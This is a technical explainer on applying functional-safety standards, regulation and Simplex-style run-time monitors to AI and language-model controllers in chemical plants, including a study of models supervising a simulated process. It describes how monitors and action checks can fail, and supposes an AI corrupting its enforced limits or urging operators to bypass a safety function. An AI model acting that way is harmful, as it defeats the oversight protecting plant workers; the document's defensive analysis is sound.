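The new edition of IEC 61508 will clarify how the standard applies to AI, based on "software technology class". In a draft that BSI, the British standards body, opened for comment, the standard applies fully to class I software, but to class II only together with a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. For class III, a note allows integrity levels for the hardware that runs the software, but the draft offers no route for the software itself. The final wording may differ.

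The new software part also gives more attention to verification. IEC has clarified the requirements on formal methods and added requirements on regression testing, in which developers repeat old tests after a change. Determinism makes regression testing much easier. The new part also refers to an August 2024 IEC specification on using mathematics and logic to establish exact properties of software.

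### Technology classes and usage levels

The three classes come from ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that offers guidance and sets no requirements. India adopted the text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The classes describe how well developers can show that an AI component has the properties it needs:

- *Class I:* developers can use the existing safety standards.
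- *Class II:* the existing standards aren't enough, but developers can fill the gap with additional methods, such as extra verification.
- *Class III:* nobody knows a set of methods that would be enough.

Parts of one system can belong to different classes. The ordinary code that multiplies a network's numbers may be class I, while the trained model is class II or III.

The report also sorts AI by how it is used. At level A it is part of a safety system, and at level B it only helps people develop one. At level C it isn't part of a safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by changing the number of demands on that function. At level D, separation and limits on its behaviour prevent it from affecting the safety function.

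The vessel's feed network fits level C because bad set points cause demands. If it were class III, the report would offer no known way to reduce the risk sufficiently. At level D, engineers can apply ordinary safety concepts to AI of any class. The owner therefore has good reason to limit the network's set points so that no permitted value can create a demand. IEC 61511 is more lenient, because it lets an engineer assume 0.088 dangerous failures a year for any ordinary control system that performs that well. The two documents agree if the engineer can show that an opaque network meets this modest figure, but neither provides a method for showing it.

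For classes I and II, the report mainly requires verifiability. It adds that compatibility with safety requirements is easier to show when the model is transparent, reasonably complete and based on known science. It also assumes something close to determinism at levels A to C, where the AI may learn only before it goes into service. It allows learning during operation only at level D.

Developers who want to use class II software will need TS 22440, which is meant to supply the additional requirements. At least Part 3, which contains examples, is unfinished. Committees finished commenting on a draft of it on 10 April 2026, and the listing for IEC's *Artificial Intelligence* still shows it as a project. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, Ladkin (2024) discusses TR 5469 and describes how to verify and validate machine-learning subsystems in safety-critical applications as an open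 question. If the question remains open, a finished TS 22440 could specify what evidence to collect without showing that the evidence is sufficient.

### European law on self-evolving and high-risk systems

Standards become binding mainly when a law, regulator or contract refers to them. The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in June 2023, is due to apply from 20 January 2027. It requires an outside body to assess certain products before they are sold, including safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". A camera system that learns to recognise people and stops a robot when someone comes close could fall under this rule. The vessel's feed network probably wouldn't, because it is not a safety component of a machine.

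The regulation also covers control systems with self-evolving behaviour that operate with some autonomy. These systems must not make a machine act outside its defined task and movement space. The limits of the machine's behaviour must therefore be predictable, even if each movement is not. Manufacturers must also make it possible to correct the machine at any time and to record data on safety-related decisions, and the data must be kept for a year. These records help investigators reconstruct an accident, but they don't make the network interpretable.

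The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". The term clearly fits a network that keeps learning after installation, but it may not fit one that learned from data in the factory and then stopped. A deterministic network with fixed parameters might therefore avoid the outside assessment, although it could be just as wrong about an unusual situation as one that keeps learning.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers more kinds of product. It treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs outside assessment under certain other EU laws. It also lists high-risk uses, which include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not chemical production. The 2024 text defines a safety component to include any component whose failure endangers people or property. The feed network could meet that definition, but whether it counted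 as high-risk would also depend on the product it was part of and how that product was assessed.

The main duties for high-risk systems correspond to different properties:

| Duty in the 2024 text | Property it mainly concerns |
|---|---|
| Test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance | Predictability of outcomes |
| Perform consistently in accuracy and robustness | Predictability of outcomes |
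| Let users interpret the output and use it appropriately | Interpretability |
| Let people monitor the system, override it and stop it | Interpretability, and control from outside |
| Record events automatically | None directly, though the logs help people diagnose faults |

The act doesn't require a system to give the same output every time, nor does it require formal proof. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026 or August 2027, depending on the type of system. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, so a plant owner has to check which date applies.

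The National Academies committee concluded in 2025 that government guidance on AI had made real progress but couldn't by itself meet the strict requirements of safety-critical systems. The committee called for regulators to align general AI rules with each industry's standards. With the vessel, for example, a company could satisfy every duty in the table without knowing how often the pressure will exceed 3,000 kPa, because none of those duties requires a hazard rate.

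### The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners

On 3 December 2025, CISA and eight partner agencies published voluntary guidance that deals directly with industrial plants. The agencies warn against letting language models make safety decisions because the models are unreliable. This unreliability is a lack of predictability in outcomes, not a lack of determinism.

The agencies' other advice is more useful for the feed network. They recommend that owners set safe operating bounds, watch for gradual changes in the model's accuracy, and define in advance when the plant should return to ordinary automation. For the vessel, the PLC could ignore the network and use a fixed set point of 300 litres an hour whenever a reading falls outside the range of the training data. The engineer could verify this rule without understanding the network. The agencies also advise owners to prefer interpretable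 models where possible, mainly so that people can audit decisions and diagnose errors.

CISA and its partners also advise owners to limit AI's active control of a plant without a "human in the loop". This works well for slow decisions, such as when to replace a pump. But the feed network issues 1,440 set points a day, and an operator who had to approve each one would soon stop checking carefully. An operator also couldn't serve as the final safeguard, because pressure rising at 20 kPa a second goes from 2,800 to 3,000 kPa in ten seconds. The agencies recognise part of the problem, warning that trouble can escalate before operators notice it.

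According to the National Academies committee, developers in many industries should show that a safety-critical system is safe without human intervention before it is used. The committee considers it generally inconsistent with this practice to justify a medical AI tool on the grounds that a doctor makes the final decision, as companies sometimes do. For the vessel, this supports having the operator supervise the network's slower trends, such as a gradual rise in average pressure, and making the automatic safety function solely responsible for stopping the feed in time.

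## AI controllers behind independent protection

If an automatic safety function can stop the feed in time by itself, the vessel's owner may not have to prove much about the feed network. The network can be large, opaque and sometimes wrong, provided that something simpler limits the damage. Hospitals already rely on this idea when they let patients press a button to get more morphine from an infusion pump after major surgery, since nobody can verify that a patient will use the button safely. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, gives this as an example of a system that has to be safe even when one of its components acts unsafely.

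### The Simplex design

Sha calls the general method "using simplicity to control complexity" and illustrates it with sorting. Suppose a programmer has proved that a slow sorting program is correct but can't verify a much faster one. A small verified program runs the fast one and lets it rearrange the items in a list, but not add, change or delete them. The small program then checks that the result is in order, which takes only one pass through the list. If the fast program gives a wrong answer or takes too long, the slow one sorts the list instead. The final list is therefore correct whatever the fast program does.

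A plant controller is harder to check, because nobody can tell from a set point alone whether it is the right one. But engineers can often work out whether the plant could still recover if the set point turned out to be wrong. The Simplex design relies on this. As Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, describe it, the design has three parts:

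- a high-performance controller, which comes with no guarantee of safety
- a safe controller, which is simple and can bring the plant back from trouble or stop it
- a run-time monitor, which decides which of the two is in charge.

The engineers setting up the monitor need to know the recoverable region, meaning all the plant conditions from which the safe controller can still succeed. Suppose the vessel's safe controller holds the feed at 300 litres an hour, and engineers have shown that after it takes over, the pressure rises by at most another 150 kPa before it falls, whatever the network was doing. The safety function shuts the feed valve at 2,800 kPa, so leaving sensor errors aside, the monitor has to switch controllers by 2,650 kPa to avoid a shutdown. Below that pressure, the network can choose any set point up to its cap.

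The network's freedom depends on the quality of this analysis. If a more detailed study showed that the pressure would rise by at most 90 kPa, the monitor could wait until the pressure reached 2,710 kPa. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes the same limitation for mobile robots. Its system switches between several safe controllers as conditions change, which gives the unverified controller more freedom.

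The monitor can also leave the complex controller in charge and reject or alter individual commands, which *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls shielding. The PLC does this if it cuts a request for 600 litres an hour to the cap of 500.

Nesti and colleagues built a Simplex system on a single chip and tested it on a pendulum and a small rover. The neural network ran under an ordinary operating system, where its response times varied a lot. The monitor and the safe controller ran in a separate, protected part of the chip, and the monitor could switch controllers if the network responded late. Only the monitor and the safe controller therefore needed deterministic timing. Nesti and colleagues warn that repeated switching between controllers can make a system unstable. The vessel's monitor could prevent this by returning control to the network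 only after the pressure had fallen to 2,500 kPa.

The Boeing 777 uses the same idea. It has a sophisticated flight controller and a simpler one based on the control laws of the older 747. Sha says the sophisticated controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the simpler one can handle.

In a process plant, the monitor works alongside the safety instrumented system. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a similar arrangement in nuclear power. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system intervenes to keep it within a safe range while it continues to operate, and a shutdown system stops the plant if the limitation system fails. The safety claim depends on the shutdown system. The limitation system almost certainly reduces the number of demands on the shutdown system, which helps because emergency shutdowns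 are disruptive and expensive.

### Littlewood and Rushby's bound

Two protective channels are usually better than one, but how much better is hard to estimate because some demands are harder to handle than others. Suppose each channel fails on one demand in 1,000. If the failures were independent, both channels would fail together on one demand in a million. If all the failures instead happened among the hardest 1% of demands, each channel would fail on a tenth of those. Both would then fail together on one demand in 10,000, even if their failures were otherwise unrelated.

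Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a way round this problem when one channel is very simple. Their work grew out of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the UK, where either of two protection systems could shut down the reactor. One ran about 100,000 lines of software, so nobody could plausibly claim it had no faults. It was required to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The other was hard-wired and so simple that engineers might have been able to claim it had no design faults.

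Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Let p<sub>A</sub> be the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand. Let p<sub>B</sub> be the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that it has at least one fault that would make it fail on some demand. The argument then runs as follows:

1. If B is perfect, it acts on every demand, so the system doesn't fail.
2. If A works on this demand, the system doesn't fail either.
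3. The system can therefore fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does.
4. B either has a fault or it doesn't, whichever demand comes next. If p<sub>A</sub> is already known, finding out that B is imperfect doesn't change the chance that A will fail on this demand.
5. The probability that both channels fail is therefore at most p<sub>A</sub> × p<sub>B</sub>.

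With p<sub>A</sub> = 10<sup>−3</sup> and p<sub>B</sub> = 10<sup>−2</sup>, the bound is 10<sup>−5</sup>, or one failure in 100,000 demands. The value of p<sub>B</sub> means that the engineers are 99% sure B will never fail, however many demands it faces, and is not a failure rate. Evidence for this can include a precise specification, a proof that the software meets it, and tests without failures. If a test reveals a failure, the engineers can no longer claim that B is perfect and have to replace it.

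The bound covers only design faults. Hardware failures need a separate calculation, and for the vessel they could easily matter more. If both channels close the same shut-off valve and it sticks on one demand in 1,000, the system fails on at least one demand in 1,000 however good the software is.

### When both channels share a mistake

The independence in step 4 holds when the engineers know the true values of p<sub>A</sub> and p<sub>B</sub>. In practice they have to estimate both, and the same misunderstanding can distort both estimates.

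Suppose again that contaminated batches cause one demand in 500. These batches react so fast that the feed valve has to shut at 2,600 kPa, but both channels are specified to shut it at 2,800. On those demands, both channels act as specified but too late. The system fails on at least 0.2% of demands, 200 times the bound of 10<sup>−5</sup>. The proof about channel B is correct but doesn't help, because it uses the wrong threshold. The tests of channel A might not reveal the problem either, if the testers count closing the valve at 2,800 kPa as a pass.

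Littlewood and Rushby define a perfect channel as one that never fails to do what safety requires, which is stricter than meeting a written specification. Channel B was never perfect by this definition, so the true value of p<sub>B</sub> was 1. The formula would still have given a valid bound with the true values. The engineers mistakenly treated a proof against the specification as nearly a proof of perfection.

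To allow for such mistakes, Littlewood and Rushby add a term C, the probability that some fault affects both channels. They cautiously assume that such a fault would make the system fail every time. They suggest 10<sup>−5</sup> as a plausible value for C, which brings the total in the example to about 2 × 10<sup>−5</sup>. Reducing p<sub>A</sub> and p<sub>B</sub> further would gain little, because the total can't fall below C. If the vessel's engineers thought there was even a 1% chance that the threshold was wrong, C would be 0.01, and the work on both channels would hardly affect the total.

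Littlewood and Rushby also describe a rule, from a related paper by Littlewood and Povyakalo, that doesn't assume the two estimates are independent. Engineers multiply the claimed bounds on the two probabilities and add their doubts about each bound. If they are 95% sure that p<sub>A</sub> is below 10<sup>−3</sup> and 90% sure that p<sub>B</sub> is below 10<sup>−2</sup>, their doubts add up to 15%, so they can be at least 85% sure that the system fails on fewer than one demand in 100,000.

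The feed network runs continuously rather than on demand, so a second version of the bound fits it better. The rate of dangerous failures that the monitor misses is at most the controller's failure rate times the probability that the monitor is imperfect, plus the rate of failures from anything the two share, such as a sensor. If the network would endanger the vessel twice a year and the monitor has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the first term is 0.02 a year. The owner would still need the safety function behind it.

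### Alhazmi's simulated chemical plant

*Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (Alhazmi, 2026) tested language models in this kind of arrangement on the Tennessee Eastman process, a widely used simulation based on a real chemical process. Like the vessel, the simulated plant has a pressure limit of 3,000 kPa, at which an interlock shuts it down. Other interlocks respond to the reactor's temperature and the liquid levels in three vessels.

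Basic controllers ran the plant, and the language model supervised them, as an operator would. The software called the model when an alarm sounded and at regular intervals, up to 12 times in each 48-hour episode. Each time, it followed the same steps:

1. The software gave the model a summary of the measurements, including how close each one was to its limit and how fast it was moving.
2. The model could try out an action on a simulator that didn't include the actual disturbance.
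3. It chose one diagnosis from a list of 12 and one action. It could change one of nine set points, switch on one of two protective components that engineers had already designed, run one of four approved procedures, do nothing, or shut the plant down. It had no way to move a valve directly.
4. A checking program tested the action against fixed limits. For set-point changes and protective components, it also simulated the next six hours. If it rejected an action, the model could revise it once.

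Alhazmi used 13 scenarios. In five, the plant needed no intervention. In another five, basic control always led to a shutdown. The other three involved a product change that basic control couldn't achieve. Each scenario ran three times with different measurement noise, making 39 episodes for each controller. An episode counted as a success if the plant stayed within its limits for 48 hours without shutting down.

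| Controller | Successes out of 39 | Interlock shutdowns | Model cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic control | 24 | 15 | – |
| Advanced control designed by engineers | 39 | 0 | – |
| Claude Sonnet-5, high reasoning effort | 39 | 0 | $2.32 |
| Claude Sonnet-5, low reasoning effort | 38 | 1 | $1.31 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37 | 2 | $0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 | 0 | $0.07 |

The language models had three shutdowns in 156 episodes, without training for the task. The main model, Sonnet-5 at high effort, was slightly more cautious than the engineers' advanced control. In the 15 episodes where basic control failed, peak pressure averaged 2,774 kPa under the model and 2,797 kPa under the advanced control, but the model ran one of the feeds about 19% lower.

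Alhazmi also wrote a short table of fixed rules, such as cutting production when the pressure became critical. The table kept the plant within its limits just as well, because switching on the ready-made protective components was enough. But Sonnet-5 named the right cause in all 15 of those episodes, and the rule table in only two. This scoring is generous, since a diagnosis counted if it was right at any point in the episode, and the model often named other causes first. Even so, a correct diagnosis could help an operator decide what to repair. The study included no problems that the ready-made components didn't fit, so it doesn't show that the model would do better than the rules on those.

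The model's actions also depended on the summary it was given. In one scenario, the operators asked for a different product mix, and Sonnet-5 did nothing in all three runs. The summary listed the target and the measurement but not the difference between them. When Alhazmi added the difference, the model corrected the mix every time.

### A good trial and a claim made beforehand

Alhazmi then ran Sonnet-5 at high effort again, first without the six-hour simulation check and then with no checks at all. The plant stayed within its limits in all 39 episodes of both runs. In the original run, the simulation check had never rejected anything, and the fixed limits had stopped three proposals, all at or just beyond a limit. Alhazmi concludes that the model itself made the good decisions, which is a fair reading for this one model. Alhazmi didn't run the other three configurations without checks,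 and the fixed limits had stopped 10, 13 and 27 of their proposals.

The checks made no difference to the results of this trial, but an engineer has to make a safety claim before the plant starts. The checks let the engineer promise that no set point will leave its permitted range, whichever model the owner installs and whatever it outputs. Without them, the engineer could find out whether the set points stay in range only by watching the plant run.

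The trial is also much too small to show that the failure probability is low. Basic control failed in 15 of the 39 episodes, so only those resemble demands. By the arithmetic used earlier for the safety function, 15 successes in a row rule out, with 99% confidence, only failure probabilities above 26%, which isn't enough for even the lowest integrity level. Even that bound is too favourable, because the 15 episodes were five scenarios repeated with different noise.

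Alhazmi didn't rerun the model on identical episodes either, so the study can't show how often the same situation would have led to a different decision. Alhazmi saved every answer and can replay the whole trial exactly, but a replay only reproduces the decisions the model made the first time.

Alhazmi argues that the results contradict the view that language models are too random to use in or above a safety-critical control loop. The results do show that a model with random outputs can supervise this simulated plant well. But Alhazmi claims no integrity level, and the design keeps the safety instrumented system in place below the model. The simulated interlocks also read the plant's true state, and no sensor failed, so the protection worked perfectly in every episode.

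### How approved actions added up to a shutdown

The checking program had approved every action that led to the three shutdowns:

- Sonnet-5 at low effort blamed a sticking valve when the real problem was the mixture of reactants. It kept correcting set points until one vessel, the stripper, was too full.
- GLM-5.2 intervened in a disturbance that would have corrected itself, and the stripper ran empty.
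- In another episode, GLM-5.2 diagnosed the problem correctly, then changed its mind and responded to a loss of feed that hadn't happened. The stripper overfilled again.

The checking program looked at one action at a time, and its simulation didn't include the real disturbance, so it could predict that a harmful action was safe. It also compared each action with doing nothing from that moment on. Suppose, as a simplified example, that the stripper is 50% full and an action makes the level rise by 3 percentage points an hour. The forecast for six hours later is 68%, so the action passes. Three hours later the level is 59%, and a second action raises the rate to 5 points an hour. The forecast is now 89%, so it passes too. After another three hours the level is 74%, and the stripper will be full in just over five hours even if the model does nothing. The program rejects an action that would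 cause a shutdown more than six minutes sooner than doing nothing would, but by now doing nothing also leads to a shutdown.

Alhazmi suggests checking the whole path of the plant instead of single actions. The Simplex design can do this by accepting an action only if the monitor calculates that the safe controller could still recover the plant afterwards. No sequence of accepted actions can then take the plant beyond recovery, but only if the model of the plant allows for the worst disturbance. Alhazmi's simulator assumed instead that the disturbance would stay as last estimated.

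Unnecessary actions were common but usually harmless. In the scenarios that needed no help, the models intervened in 42 of 60 episodes, and only one of those ended in a shutdown.

### Cooling at Google and distillation at ENEOS Materials

Companies have used AI to control equipment in similar arrangements for several years. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system that directly controlled cooling in several Google data centres. Every five minutes, neural networks used readings from thousands of sensors to predict how possible actions would affect energy use. The system discarded actions it rated as low-confidence and checked the rest against safety limits written by the operators. The data centre's own control system then checked the chosen actions against a separate set of limits. If the AI broke a limit, or an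 operator switched it off, the data centre switched smoothly back to ordinary rule-based control.

Google also kept the system within a narrow operating range, accepting smaller savings, but still reported average energy savings of about 30% after a few months. There is little public evidence about the system's current status, though Data Centre Magazine (2026) described it in the present tense in January. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) still cites Google's 2016 claim of up to 40% less cooling energy as the industry's best-known benchmark, and warns that such figures are not always comparable.

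*"A world's first" is now routine*, from the automation company Yokogawa, describes the use of its AI controller at an ENEOS Materials chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. The controller is used on a column that separates butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Operators had been adjusting two valves by hand because ordinary automation couldn't compensate for changes in the weather. Yokogawa trained the controller on a simulator. Operators then typed its suggested valve settings into the control system themselves before it began setting the valves directly.

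The controller ran the column for 35 days in early 2022. During that time, operators phoned a manager several times to ask whether they could stop it, because it moved the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. They couldn't predict its exact actions, but they could see whether the liquid level stayed close to its target. The plant has separate safety instrumentation, and staff can switch the AI off and return to normal control. A revised version of the controller followed in April, and Yokogawa (2023) announced its formal adoption after almost a year of testing. The company's undated account says it is still in routine use and that steam use is down 40%.

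In October 2025, Yokogawa (2025) announced a larger installation at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several AI controllers control acid gas removal. Yokogawa trained them on a simulator, introduced them in three phases and connected them to the plant's existing control system to use its safety functions. In the first results, the plant used 10% to 15% less steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases. A detailed evaluation was still under way.

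Companies with an interest in the products reported these savings, and none of them stated in their announcements how often the protection had to act. At Yokkaichi, staff put the controller's reliability at 100%. Even a year without failure would only rule out, with 99% confidence, a rate above 4.6 failures a year. That limit may be good enough for a controller behind independent protection, but only if the protection can handle that many demands.

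### Where the protection gives out

The vessel's safety function meets the owner's limit only if it faces no more than 0.1 demands a year. If the network ran the vessel so close to the threshold that demands rose to two a year, the hazard rate would be 20 times higher, about one event in 500 years. To meet the limit, the safety function could then fail on no more than one demand in 20,000, which is in the SIL 4 range that IEC tells process companies to avoid.

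A run-time monitor that stopped nine out of ten of these excursions would reduce demands to 0.2 a year, still twice the owner's limit. If the monitor ran in the ordinary PLC, the engineer couldn't count that reduction in the safety claim, because an ordinary control system gets no credit for stopping demands it caused. The owner could still count how often the monitor intervenes. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend tracking such minor violations as early warnings. Ten interventions in the first month would show that something was wrong long before there had been enough demands on the safety function to reveal it.

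Shared sensors also weaken the protection. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that if a self-driving car's safety checks rely on the car's own perception system, they cannot protect a pedestrian whom that system has missed. The vessel is easier to protect because an ordinary sensor can measure pressure without AI. That advantage would disappear if the owner replaced the safety function's fixed threshold with one that a neural network adjusted for each batch.

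Identical copies don't solve this, as Ariane 5 showed. *GURU* (2026) reports that software faults shared by every copy are also the main common-cause concern in nuclear plants' digital controls. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends using different algorithms or different kinds of sensor. For the vessel, the safety function could also monitor temperature, since a blocked pressure line wouldn't affect that reading. Canadian nuclear rules go further and require complete separation between safety and control systems, according to *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*.

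The design works best when the plant has a safe state to go to. Closing the feed valve protects the vessel because the reaction soon dies down without fresh feed. If operators loaded the whole batch at the start, closing the valve would do nothing, and the safety function would need to cool the contents or release the pressure. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so a false alarm can itself be dangerous. Littlewood and Rushby describe American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, an Airbus A300 whose monitoring system treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as faulty data. The aircraft was stalling and did roll that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main instruments while they were trying to recover.

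Even in a chemical plant, stopping carries risk. Alhazmi notes that accidents are concentrated in start-ups and shutdowns, so a monitor that stops the plant too readily can add to the danger.

Finally, engineers sometimes assume limits that nothing enforces. A supplier may say that the feed network never sets a rate above 500 litres an hour because its training data never exceeded that figure, or someone may write the same limit into a language model's instructions. Neither prevents a rate of 600, whereas a limit in the PLC program does. Staff at Yokkaichi say their controller operates within 5% of the target level. That could describe a limit enforced by separate logic or just the controller's normal performance, and only an enforced limit would hold if the controller malfunctioned.

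The controller must also be unable to interfere with enforcement. Sha requires proof that faults in the complex component can't corrupt the simple one. If the network's computer can also write to the part of the PLC's memory that stores the cap, a software fault could raise the cap along with the set point.

### Must the model be narrow, or only its permitted actions?

The owner could use a general-purpose language model to choose the feed set point instead of a small network trained only for that job. There is a good argument that this makes no difference to safety, because the set point is still a single number, the PLC still caps it, and the safety function still closes the valve at 2,800 kPa. Sha's sorting system is correct whatever does the sorting, and Alhazmi used three general-purpose models, each restricted to the same limited list of actions. A general model might handle a contaminated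 batch better, because its training data covers chemistry that never appeared in the plant's log.

Bloomfield and Rushby partly support this view. They argue that if a system has a specific function, engineers can predict its hazards from that function and the system's surroundings. For a general-purpose system, engineers would have to consider everything that people might use it for. But Bloomfield and Rushby count a system built on a language model as specific if its function is specific. For example, a medical advice system should have no way to query its language model about how to make chemical weapons.

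The argument for a narrow model is based on the demand rate. Limits on actions determine the worst the controller can do directly, but the model determines how often the plant approaches those limits. Engineers can simulate a small network millions of times and may be able to prove some properties of its behavior near normal operation. They can do much less with a large language model, which its supplier may replace with a new version every few months.

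A language model can also affect the plant through what it writes. Suppose it reports that a pressure sensor is faulty and recommends bypassing it until it is replaced. An operator who believes the report may switch off the safety function, which the model had no permission to change. A network that outputs only a number can't do this. The list of permitted actions therefore has to include any text that people might act on.

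Limiting the model to narrow actions is enough to protect the vessel from a bad set point, provided that separate equipment enforces the limits and the demand rate stays low. It isn't enough if the model also advises the people who can override the protection. The owner could keep the model's text off the operators' screens, but would then lose the diagnoses, which were the model's main advantage over the rule table in Alhazmi's trial.
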